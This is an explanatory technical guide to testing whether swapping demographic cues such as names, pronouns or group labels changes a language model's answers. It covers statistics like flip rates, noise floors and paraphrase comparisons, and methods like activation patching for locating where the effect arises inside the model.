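# Locating where in a model a demographic substitution changes its behavior

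## What a demographic swap is and what happens to it inside a model

A demographic swap replaces a word in a prompt that signals a person's group (a name, a pronoun or a group label) and leaves the rest unchanged. Two prompts that differ only in this way are called paired prompts. The method comes from studies of human employers. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that job applicants with White-associated names received roughly 50% more callbacks than comparable applicants with Black-associated names (recounted in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026). With a language model whose internals are open, a researcher can run the same comparison thousands of times and inspect every number the model computes to produce its answer.

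Suppose a prompt contains a job description and a résumé and ends by asking whether the candidate should get an interview, Yes or No. A researcher runs it once with name A at the top of the résumé and once with name B, which people associate with a different group. The model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit. The logit difference is the score for Yes minus the score for No. In this invented example, it is 0.80 for name A and 0.20 for name B, so swapping A for B lowers it by 0.60. If Yes and No are the only possible answers, the chance of Yes falls from 69% to 55%. A model that always picks the likelier word would answer Yes for both names, so a researcher who recorded only the answers would miss the effect.

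Real models show such effects, and their direction is hard to guess. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on candidate profiles for 177 occupations. Models with instruction tuning (later training to follow requests) selected female candidates 13% more often than otherwise identical male ones and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In earlier experiments, human employers had given Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses. Because the direction is hard to guess, the example does not say which groups names A and B belong to.

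### From the name to the answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens, or words and pieces of words. Two names that a person would treat as equivalent can have different numbers of tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei give the example of a tokenizer that keeps "Emily" whole but splits "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". They checked about 7,500 fairly common names against 12 tokenizers. Of the names associated with White men, 64.8% were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with only 12.1% of those associated with Black women. A swap can therefore change the number of tokens along with the group, which shifts the position of every later word. Comparing two runs position by position requires either names with the same number of tokens or realigned prompts.

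The model next turns each token into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examines Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and uses 3,072 numbers per token. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose units are called neurons, transforms the vector at each position without access to the others. An activation is the vector that a component produces at one token position.

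Heads and MLPs add their output to the vector they receive, so each position keeps a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, treat this additivity as central, because it lets a researcher break the computation into contributions from single components. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$, leaving out a normalization step,

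$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream, $a$ is what the attention heads add and $m$ is what the MLP adds. Subtract the run with name B from the run with name A and the same bookkeeping holds for the difference between them:

$$\Delta x_i^{L} = \Delta x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \Delta a_i^{\ell} + \Delta m_i^{\ell} \right)$$

If both names have the same number of tokens, this sum limits the paths by which the 0.60 effect can reach the output. Before the name, the two runs are identical because attention heads don't read from later positions. At the name, the difference starts with the embedding. At the final position, where the model produces its answer, both prompts have the same token, so $\Delta x_i^{0}$ is zero. An MLP there cannot create a difference because its input comes only from that position. Attention heads must therefore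 carry the whole effect from the name to the final position, either directly or through the tokens in between. MLPs at the final position can then increase or reduce it.

The best-known account of how a model processes information about a subject comes from research on factual recall. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They found that early MLPs add related information to the vector at the subject's last token. When they translated GPT-2's vector at that position back into words, close to half of the top 50 in the upper layers were related to the subject, compared with about 4% for the average of the raw embeddings. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute needed to complete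 the sentence. Blocking the final position's access to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

A name in a résumé plausibly takes a similar route. Early layers would add associations to it, possibly including gender and ethnicity, and later heads would carry some of them to the position of the answer. This is a guess by analogy with facts, and the route for facts depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention layers contributed more in Qwen models.

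More direct evidence exists for gender, though it comes from search models, which score how well a document matches a query. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) compared documents that differed only in gendered words. They found the gender signal in the input embeddings and then in a small set of attention heads in the last two layers. The embedding result follows from the design, since only the gendered words differed, so the result about the heads is more informative. Those heads also carried information about whether the document's words matched the query, so switching them off would disturb the search as well as the gender effect.

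At the last layer the model converts the final position's vector into scores. Each possible answer has its own vector of weights $w$, and its logit is the dot product of those weights with the residual stream: multiply the two lists number by number and add up. With the normalization held fixed, the effect of the swap is

$$(w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}) \cdot \Delta x$$

The difference between the two weight vectors is a direction, meaning a line through the space of possible activations along which something varies, here the model's leaning towards Yes. Suppose a model's vectors have only two numbers, the answer direction is (2, 0), and the swap changes the final vector by (0.3, 2.0). The dot product of the direction and the change is 2 × 0.3 + 0 × 2.0 = 0.60. The second number changes far more than the first, and an observer could immediately tell from it which name was in the prompt,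 but it has no effect on the answer.

An intervention changes an activation while the model runs and lets the remaining layers compute from the altered value. One kind, activation patching, copies an activation from the run with name A into the run with name B. Others remove a component's contribution or add a multiple of a direction to the activation.

### Four questions that need separate evidence

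Someone who wants to find and remove the 0.60 has four things to establish:

1. Where can an observer read the group from the activations?
2. Where does that information affect the answer?
3. Where would an edit change the answer?
4. Does the edit fix the behavior?

Researchers usually test readability with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on activations. *It's How You Ask* reports probes that predict whether the name signed under a message is associated with women or men. They performed at chance on the embeddings, peaked at 71.7% accuracy at layer 5 and stayed between 61% and 68% in most later layers. The group is therefore readable, though imperfectly, over much of the network. As with the second number in the toy model, this doesn't show whether later layers use it.

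In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested how much the information a probe can read from a model differs from the information the model uses to judge statements true or false. They broke the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features, which are learned directions of which only a few are active at a time. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True-minus-False logit difference was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing an equal number that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The difference was smaller when they repeated the test over five random seeds (10.5% against 5.9%), but the order stayed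 the same.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects. Patching some middle-layer positions changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count there. A search that starts from the layer where probes recover the most can therefore miss the layer that affects the answer. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) reports a similar gap for demographic identity, where a model's internal map of groups resembled real survey differences but had little effect on its answers.

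If patching shows that the name's information affects the hiring answer at layer 10, that layer may still not be the best place to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the layers that a tracing method picked out for factual knowledge with the layers where changing the weights worked best. Once the choice of layer was accounted for, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which tested models that generate text by a different process, found a correlation of .98 between tracing and editing success in one model and .33 in another. Location is a useful guide to the mechanism, but an investigator still has to try edits at several layers and compare them. One reason tracing can fail to predict editing success is that other components can compensate when one changes,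 which Barez and colleagues list among the factors that keep a well-tested explanation from giving reliable control.

Even an edit that closes the gap may do so without acting on the demographic attribute. Chen and colleagues tried both adding and subtracting a male-minus-female vector in the embeddings of one of their search models, and the score differences shrank towards zero either way. If the vector had controlled gender, adding and subtracting it should have moved the scores in opposite directions, as happened when they intervened on the late attention heads. They leave open whether the embedding edit neutralized gender or just injected noise.

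### When the group should matter

Whether a difference needs fixing depends on the task. For hiring, Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, count an attribute as irrelevant if it should not change a rational assessor's estimate of a person's expertise when profession and education are held constant. Gender, race and socioeconomic status are irrelevant by that standard, so the target for the 0.60 is zero, within noise.

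In medicine, whether swapping the patient's sex should change a model's answer depends on the case. Sex affects the probability of prostate cancer or preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, so a model that gave both sexes the same answer would be wrong. In other cases, as in the hiring prompt, the answer should stay the same. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 patient descriptions in which sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. When they swapped only the sex, the four models they tested named at least one different condition among their five most likely in 58% to 78% of comparisons. Some of this difference comes from randomness in how the models pick words, since the lists differed more at settings that allow more randomness.

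A model can use the same internal signal for gender where it is medically relevant and where it is only a stereotype. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) took an activation from the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer, scaled it up, and inserted it into sentences about stereotypically female jobs, such as "The nurse was fired because". Before the insertion, OLMo-7B-Instruct continued all 26 test sentences with a female pronoun. The insertion flipped the pronoun in 25 of them. Deleting that signal everywhere might reduce the model's gender bias about nurses, but it could also make the model less accurate about prostate cancer.

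Most tests of fairness would not notice such damage. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that a model blind to group differences would do well on 32 of them. Their own set of 16,000 questions pairs cases that call for different treatment with cases that do not. For example, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director by religion, while most employers may not. One measure, DiffAware, is the share of correct answers on questions where the groups do differ:

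$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{\text{correctly differentiated}}{\text{all questions where groups differ}}$$

A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0 on difference awareness. The companion measure, CtxtAware, falls when a model also treats groups differently in cases that call for equal treatment. Across ten models, existing methods for reducing bias sometimes made difference awareness worse. Some of the benchmarks depend on contestable value judgments, such as which jobs deserve efforts to raise a group's representation, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the ones that fit their purpose.

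### Fixed and moved

An edit to the model has fixed the behavior if it passes two tests. First, on new prompts, the demographic swap changes the answer no more often than changes to the prompt that should not matter, such as a paraphrase (this rate is the noise floor). Second, the model still does its task and still uses group information where it is relevant. In the hiring example, an edit that brought the two scores to 0.52 and 0.50 would look promising, but it would count as a fix only if the gap stayed that small on other résumés and jobs, strong candidates still outscored weak ones, and the model still answered questions about prostate cancer sensibly.

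An edit has moved the behavior if the measured effect shrinks in the original test but persists under another prompt, group or outcome, or if refusals or uniform answers hide it. For example, the gap might be 0.02 on the original prompt but 0.45 once the prompt describes the company. Or the edit might push both scores down to −4, so that the gap is zero only because the model rejects everybody.

Instructions in the prompt have produced the first of these patterns. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told several commercial and open models not to discriminate and gave them résumés that differed in the candidate's name. The models showed little bias in simple prompts, so anyone who tested only those would have concluded that the bias was fixed. When the prompts added a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction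 to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favor of Black and female candidates.

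## Showing that the swap changes the answer

The 0.60 in the hiring example came from one résumé and one pair of names. The cause might be the group the names signal or some other association of those two names, or the model's score might move by that much whenever any word changes. Tracing an effect through the layers is slow, so it makes sense to find out which explanation is right first, using many pairs of prompts and only the model's outputs.

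### Choosing what to swap

A prompt can signal a group through an explicit label such as "male", a pronoun, a name, or an indirect marker such as a hobby. Of these, swapping a label changes the least besides the group. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, 2026) uses labels because names also carry ethnicity, language and culture, and pronouns can interact with stereotypes about occupations.

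However, Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point out that a label could hide a bias that a name would reveal, because developers train chat models to respond carefully to protected attributes. They gave four open models six descriptions of patients in acute pain, once with race and sex stated and once with only a name as the cue. With either cue, no difference between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The test was too small to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid prescriptions.

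English pronouns need care when swapped because they don't map one to one. "Her" becomes "him" in "I met her" but "his" in "I read her résumé". *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a swapping program that chooses between "him" and "his" using fixed rules about the neighboring words. The program also swaps "black" and "white" but leaves phrases such as "White House" unchanged.

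Names are the most realistic demographic cue for a résumé, but they also convey the most unrelated information. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name signals education, income and citizenship. Many names also hint at the decade of a person's birth. With one name per group, nobody can separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name, so Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each combination of gender and ethnic group.

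The names in a pair should also have the same number of tokens. Otherwise position 40 might hold "years" in one run and "experience" in the other, and copying an activation between the runs would change the word as well as the group.

Keeping only single-token names solves the problem but skews the sample, because fewer Black-associated names are single tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei found that frequency and length explain only part of this difference. After they accounted for both, the odds of being a single token were still 0.42 times as high for Black-associated names as for White-associated ones. An investigator who works with single-token names should therefore check the main result with pairs of two-token names.

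### Indirect markers

A résumé without a name can still reveal the applicant's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight groups (four ethnicities, each with two genders). Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone, but they did not help it identify gender, for which it scored 0.47 out of 1. Its gender score rose to 0.98 when the résumés included all four kinds of marker.

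The markers also affected the outcomes. Across 18 models, résumés with markers of Chinese men tended to rank highest, and those with markers of Malay and Indian women tended to rank lowest. Some markers could be relevant to the job, since a robotics club may suggest technical skill. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only the stated language differed, for jobs that did not require a particular language. The Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models they tested. An employer in Singapore might still value Mandarin, so this test reduces the problem of job relevance but does not eliminate it.

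Keita and colleagues measured how much of an effect comes from the name and how much from the surrounding words. They filled in each of 2,484 anonymized résumés in twelve ways and asked five models, each playing two recruiter roles, to estimate a salary. The male versions got higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. However, the male versions contained words such as "decisive" where the female versions had words such as "empathetic".

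The researchers then tested every combination of the two factors on 300 résumés with four of the models. For the ordinary recruiter role, changing only the name, title and pronouns to male raised the estimate in three models, and changing only the descriptive words raised it in all four. In the three models where the name had a clear effect, it accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. Tracing the complete swap through those models would therefore mix the effect of the name with that of the descriptive words.

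A swap of name and gender together raises the same problem. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) turned hospital records into short descriptions of emergency patients and asked five models to rate urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They paired each of 9,346 descriptions with a copy that changed the patient's gender and first name. They drew the new name from a pool that matched the patient's recorded race, so that the swap would not also change race. They counted flips, which are pairs whose two versions got different ratings, and compared how often the female and the male version got the less urgent rating.

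DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male version. Changing only the gender word and pronouns gave a ratio of 1.57, and replacing the name with another of the same gender and race gave 1.02. The gender word and pronouns therefore account for much of the bias in this model, so a trace should start with them.

Gemini-3-Flash behaved differently, with a ratio of 1.34 for the full swap but 1.00 for the gender word alone. This result is less secure because the follow-up tests on Gemini ran through a different provider from the original ones. Each partial swap produced more flips (about 19%) than the full swap had (11.7%), and the change of provider may have caused some of those flips.

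### Mean gap, flip rate and logit difference

Suppose each of $n$ pairs gets two Yes-or-No answers, one for name A and one for name B. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only A gets a Yes, and $c$ the number in which only B does. Then

$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{b - c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b + c}{n}$$

The mean gap shows which group gains overall, while the flip rate shows how often the swap changes the answer in either direction. If half the flips favor group A and half favor group B, the mean gap is zero no matter how many answers flip.

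This happens in real models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen models whether to call back candidates for real US job postings in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a White-associated name and the other a Black-associated name. The table shows flip rates for four of the models, calculated from the published counts.

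| Model | Only the White-associated name gets a Yes | Only the Black-associated name gets a Yes | Mean gap (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |

GPT-oss-120b has twice the flip rate of GPT-3.5-turbo and almost no gap. Gao and colleagues tested each gap with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that flipped:

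$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. GPT-3.5-turbo scores about 186 and GPT-oss-120b about 0.5. The test finds no racial tilt in GPT-oss-120b, but it doesn't show what caused the 2,803 flips. The flips might come from race effects that run in opposite directions for different jobs, or from a general sensitivity to names. Swapping one White-associated name for another would help distinguish these explanations, but the audit did not include such swaps.

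The direction of the race gap differs between the oldest model and most of the newer ones. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored White-associated names by 2.12 points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine favored Black-associated names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine results are not significant after correction for the number of models.

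Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favored women. Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that changes in later training explain the reversal. A single model is also weak evidence about 2023 models in general. Someone planning a trace therefore needs to measure the direction of the effect in the exact model they are studying.

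In the hiring example, the likelier answer is Yes for both names, so neither the mean gap nor the flip rate would reflect the 0.60 shift in the logit difference. Later steps also divide this shift among layers and components, so an investigator with access to the scores should record it for every pair and treat the mean gap and flip rate as supplements.

### The noise floor

Models change their answers for reasons unrelated to the demographic group. One is that the same prompt can produce different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness. In the triage audit, Young and Matthews ran 499 descriptions through Gemini-3-Flash twice and got different ratings for two of them (0.4%).

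Other models are much less stable. The audit included a condition without name, age or gender, which should leave the two prompts in a pair nearly identical. DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave different ratings in 11.9% of these pairs, compared with 12.0% when names and gender were included. The swap therefore added hardly any flips, but it changed their direction. The ratio was 2.15 against women with the cues and 1.00 without them, a difference that comparing flip rates alone would have missed.

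The floor also depends on the question. In earlier work that Young and Matthews summarize in their pain audit, a clinical AI agent changed its decision on an unchanged prompt in 2.2% of cases about intensive care and 17.9% of cases about controlled drugs. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), exchanging options A and B in BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, also changed 2.5% to 6.4% of gpt-oss-20B's answers and 40.2% to 67.2% of Qwen3.5-9B's, depending on the category. Investigators should measure the floor with the same model, task and answer format as the demographic swap.

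### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

Comparing a demographic swap with reruns of the same prompt is too weak a test, because the swap also changes the text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every such edit changes incidental wording along with the attribute. They propose comparing the swap with an edit of the same size that should not affect the answer.

The first test used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, excluding those where gender is medically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, a difference well within chance, so the 14.9% rate alone doesn't show gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter version changed its answer less often, but its rate for gender swaps (7.4%) did exceed its rate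 for paraphrases (6.0%).

To make the comparison fair, another model wrote paraphrases that changed about the same share of tokens as the gender swap. For a one-token swap, it might replace "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense". The edits need to be similar in size because larger edits cause more flips. On one triage question, the flip rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

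Yang and colleagues recommend statistics that use the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). If $P$ holds the probabilities of the possible answers to the original prompt, $Q$ those for the edited prompt, and $M$ the average of the two, then

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

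The measure is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The investigator computes it for each prompt's swap and paraphrase, then tests whether the swap's values are larger on average. In simulations, this test detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

The JSD has no direction, so Yang and colleagues add a regression for cases where there is reason to expect one:

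$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the logit difference for the swapped prompt minus that for its paraphrase, $d_i$ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The coefficient $\beta$ estimates how much the gender swap changes the logit difference, and its sign gives the direction.

They then applied these tests to data from earlier studies of bias:

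| Data | Swap | Result of the comparison with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb: 100 patient cases, three triage questions, two Llama models | Gender or writing style | 5 of 120 tests significant, all for colorful language and none for gender |
| Q-Pain: 50 pain cases, GPT-2 Large | Race and gender | 5 of 28 group comparisons significant, but in 4 of them the paraphrase also had a significant effect |
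| DiscrimEval: 70 high-stakes decisions, two Llama models | Gender, race or age | None of 14 contrasts stood out |
| Bias in Bios: 4,472 biographies, two Qwen3 models | Gender | Swapping to female lowered the score for "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5 |

Bias in Bios shows why the choice of measure matters. For Qwen3-32B, the gender swap caused only 0.7 percentage points more flips than a paraphrase, but the regression showed a clear and consistent shift of 0.5 in the score. Scores in this task typically vary by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift this small rarely changes the answer.

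The negative results may hide real effects, because a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning, which raises the floor, and because 50 or 100 cases give little statistical power. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as "indistinguishable from paraphrasing", not as proof that the model is unbiased. They did check that the method can find large effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, the gender swap flipped 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers, far above the floor.

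### How many independent pairs there are

Testing the same two names on a thousand résumés still compares only one pair of names. If the model associates one of those names with a celebrity, adding more résumés won't separate the effect of that association from the effect of demographics.

Gao and colleagues created four pairs for each job posting, so their 24,024 pairs come from only 6,006 postings. Answers about the same posting tend to be similar, and treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. They therefore estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole postings at random, keeping each posting's four pairs together. Grouping by posting made little difference here, but it could matter a great deal in a study with 50 résumés and 20 pairs for each.

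Names need the same treatment. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), a study of search models, grouped its observations by pair of names. But the same names recurred in different pairs, so some dependence may have remained. Using each name in only one pair avoids this.

Standardized effect sizes can also mislead. A common one divides the average shift in the model's answers by how much the shifts vary between people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which swaps one field at a time in the profiles of simulated survey respondents, points out that this measure gives a large score when a swap shifts everyone's answers by the same tiny amount. Reporting the shift in logits avoids the problem.

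### Asking the model

A model's reply is a poor guide to whether the group influenced its answer, although asking is easier than testing a swap. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, two people in a conflict propose different decisions and the model must support one. Liu and colleagues swapped which person was male and which was female, and also asked the model to label gender's influence on its choice.

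Across seven models, the swap changed 8.1% of decisions on average. Paraphrases might have changed as many, so the direction of the flips is better evidence that the swap matters. When a decision flipped, the model supported the woman's proposal in both versions 69% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. If the flips were noise, that share would be near 50%.

Even so, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max chose the label "No Influence" at least once in every pair that flipped. Two Llama models did so in only 5% and 7% of flipped pairs, mostly because they answered "Indirect Influence" instead. Qwen3-Max's flip rate rose from 5.6% to 7.4% without the question about gender, so the question did not create the effect.

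### When an effect is worth locating

An effect is worth tracing through the layers if it meets four conditions:

1. The group should not affect the right answer in these prompts.
2. The average shift in the logit difference has a clear direction, with an uncertainty range that excludes zero when the investigator resamples whole résumés and whole names.
3. The shift stands out from those that paraphrases of the same size and swaps between two names from the same group produce.
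4. It holds for names that played no part in finding it, and in prompts with realistic detail, since some hiring bias appears only there.

Suppose the hiring test now covers 200 résumés and 20 separate pairs of names. Swapping the names shifts the score by 0.60 on average, with a range of 0.45 to 0.75, while paraphrases and same-group names shift it by 0.05 on average. If new names and fuller prompts give similar figures, the test has shown that the swap changes the answer.

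Now suppose the average shift is only 0.03, but the demographic swap flips 12% of answers, while swapping names within the same group flips 4%. The demographic swap seems to have an effect, but its direction varies across résumés or names, so the average leaves almost nothing to trace. The investigator should look for a subset with a consistent direction, such as one type of job, and confirm it on new prompts before going further. If no subset passes that test, there is no change in behavior to locate, even though the model may still process the two groups differently inside.

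## Finding where the change enters by copying activations between runs

Once a swap has passed those checks, an investigator can look for the layers and token positions that carry its effect. The usual method is activation patching, which copies activations from the run with the other name into one small part of the model and lets the rest run as before. If the answer changes, that part carries some of the swap's effect.

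### The procedure

Take the single résumé from the first example, where the logit difference was 0.80 for name A and 0.20 for name B. The run that supplies activations is the donor (here, name A), and the run that receives them is the recipient (name B). Many papers call them clean and corrupted, or source and destination. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs:

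1. Run the model with name A and store its activations.
2. Run it with name B and record the logit difference.
3. Run it with name B again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one token position with the stored one. Let the later layers compute from the new value, and record the logit difference.

The investigator repeats the third run for every layer and position of interest, which gives a grid of results. To compare prompts with effects of different sizes, each result becomes a fraction of the whole effect:

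$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{recipient}}{\text{donor} - \text{recipient}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it reproduced the donor's answer. Here are four cells of the grid, with invented scores:

| Position patched | Layers | Logit difference after the patch | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Early | 0.74 | 90% |
| Name | Late | 0.22 | 3% |
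| Final | Early | 0.23 | 5% |
| Final | Late | 0.77 | 95% |

For the first row, the calculation is (0.74 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.90. The fractions add up to more than 100% because the early and late patches copy the same signal at different points on its path through the model.

In the early layers the difference is at the name, and in the late layers it is at the final position. Attention heads must have moved it in between. To find the layers where this happens, the investigator patches both positions at every layer and looks for where the name's score falls and the final position's score rises. If the name's score drops between layers 10 and 12 but the final position's score rises only at layer 16, the difference was at another position in between, perhaps at the word "candidate" in the question.

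*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the same shift in a grammar task. The model reads "the linguist will see the student" and must complete the passive version with "linguist". Patching worked at the subject's position in early layers and at the final position in late layers.

### Results that are almost certain in advance

Two of the high scores in the table were nearly guaranteed. At the name's position, the residual stream starts as the name's embedding, and the rest of the prompt is the same in both runs. Replacing B's embedding with A's is the same as typing name A, so it recovers 100%. A few layers later, the patch misses only the information about the name that has already moved to other positions, so the score is still close to 100%.

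At the other end of the network, copying the final position's vector after the last layer simply copies the donor's answer.

A score of 90% at the name in an early layer is therefore no evidence that the bias arises there. The middle of the grid and patches of smaller components, such as a single attention head, are more informative.

### Choosing a measure

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) suggests computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. Because the residual stream is a sum, a component can easily raise the logit difference by a fixed amount. But adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

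Probabilities can also hide components that work against an answer. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". An attention head that lowers the correct name's score was visible in the logit difference but not in the probability. The correct name's probability in the recipient run was only 0.03, so it could hardly fall further.

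Some tasks have no pair of answers to compare, for example when the model writes an email. Researchers then often use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next words:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

If $P$ comes from the patched run and $Q$ from the same run without the patch, the result measures how much the output changed but not in which direction. The value is high whether the patch turns B's answer into A's or into nonsense. Zhang and Nanda avoid this by measuring the distance to the donor's output and checking whether the patch reduces it.

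### A study of gender-associated phrasing

Both the choice of measure and the early-layer problem affect the patching result in *It's How You Ask*, which is mainly about phrasing. GPT-4 rewrote real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One used features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we" instead of "I", and the other used features they associate with men. The models tended to answer the first style in plainer language. Adding "Sign off as" and a male or female name had no detectable effect, so there was no name effect to trace.

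For 1,034 pairs of prompts, the researchers then copied the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from the men-associated version into the women-associated one, one layer at a time. The KL divergence from the unpatched output was highest at layer 0, at 6.57, and fell slowly to 5.89 at layer 15 and 5.44 at layer 22. They concluded that layers 0 to 7 contribute most to the effect of phrasing.

These results support a weaker conclusion. Replacing a whole early layer is close to replacing the prompt, so it should have a large effect no matter where in the model the reaction to phrasing arises. The divergence fell by only 17% between layers 0 and 22, and no layer stands out. The measure also can't show whether the patched outputs became more like replies to the other prompt. Some of the divergence may come from misaligned words, since the two versions of a request can differ a lot in length.

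Adding a vector for the women-associated style at layer 5, at moderate strength, made the replies hedge more, which suggests that the model uses this signal. Doubling the strength produced strings of repeated words, and subtracting the vector damaged the formatting.

### Which component, and how many layers

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller parts. Patching the residual stream tests everything the model has written at a position up to that layer, while patching an MLP or attention head tests only what that component adds. In the hiring example, the most useful heads to patch are those that write to the final position in the layers where that position's score rises.

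Sometimes no single layer has much effect because several layers act together. The investigator can then patch a window of adjacent layers, but this exaggerates how concentrated the effect is. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those from summing the single-layer effects. They advise trying single layers first and interpreting a window's score as the joint effect of all its layers.

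They also compared two ways of making the second prompt: swapping a word for a similar one, and adding random noise to the word's embedding. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as a word swap did. In the sentences about John and Mary, noise disrupted attention heads that kept working normally under a word swap. A demographic swap already replaces a word with a similar one, so there is no reason to use noise.

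If the names have different numbers of tokens, the investigator can patch only the last token, which every prompt has, as in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). This doesn't show which earlier positions carry the name's effect to that token.

### Patching in both directions

Copying an activation from run A into run B tests whether it is sufficient to produce A's answer in B. Copying B's activation into run A tests whether the activation it replaces is necessary for A's higher score.

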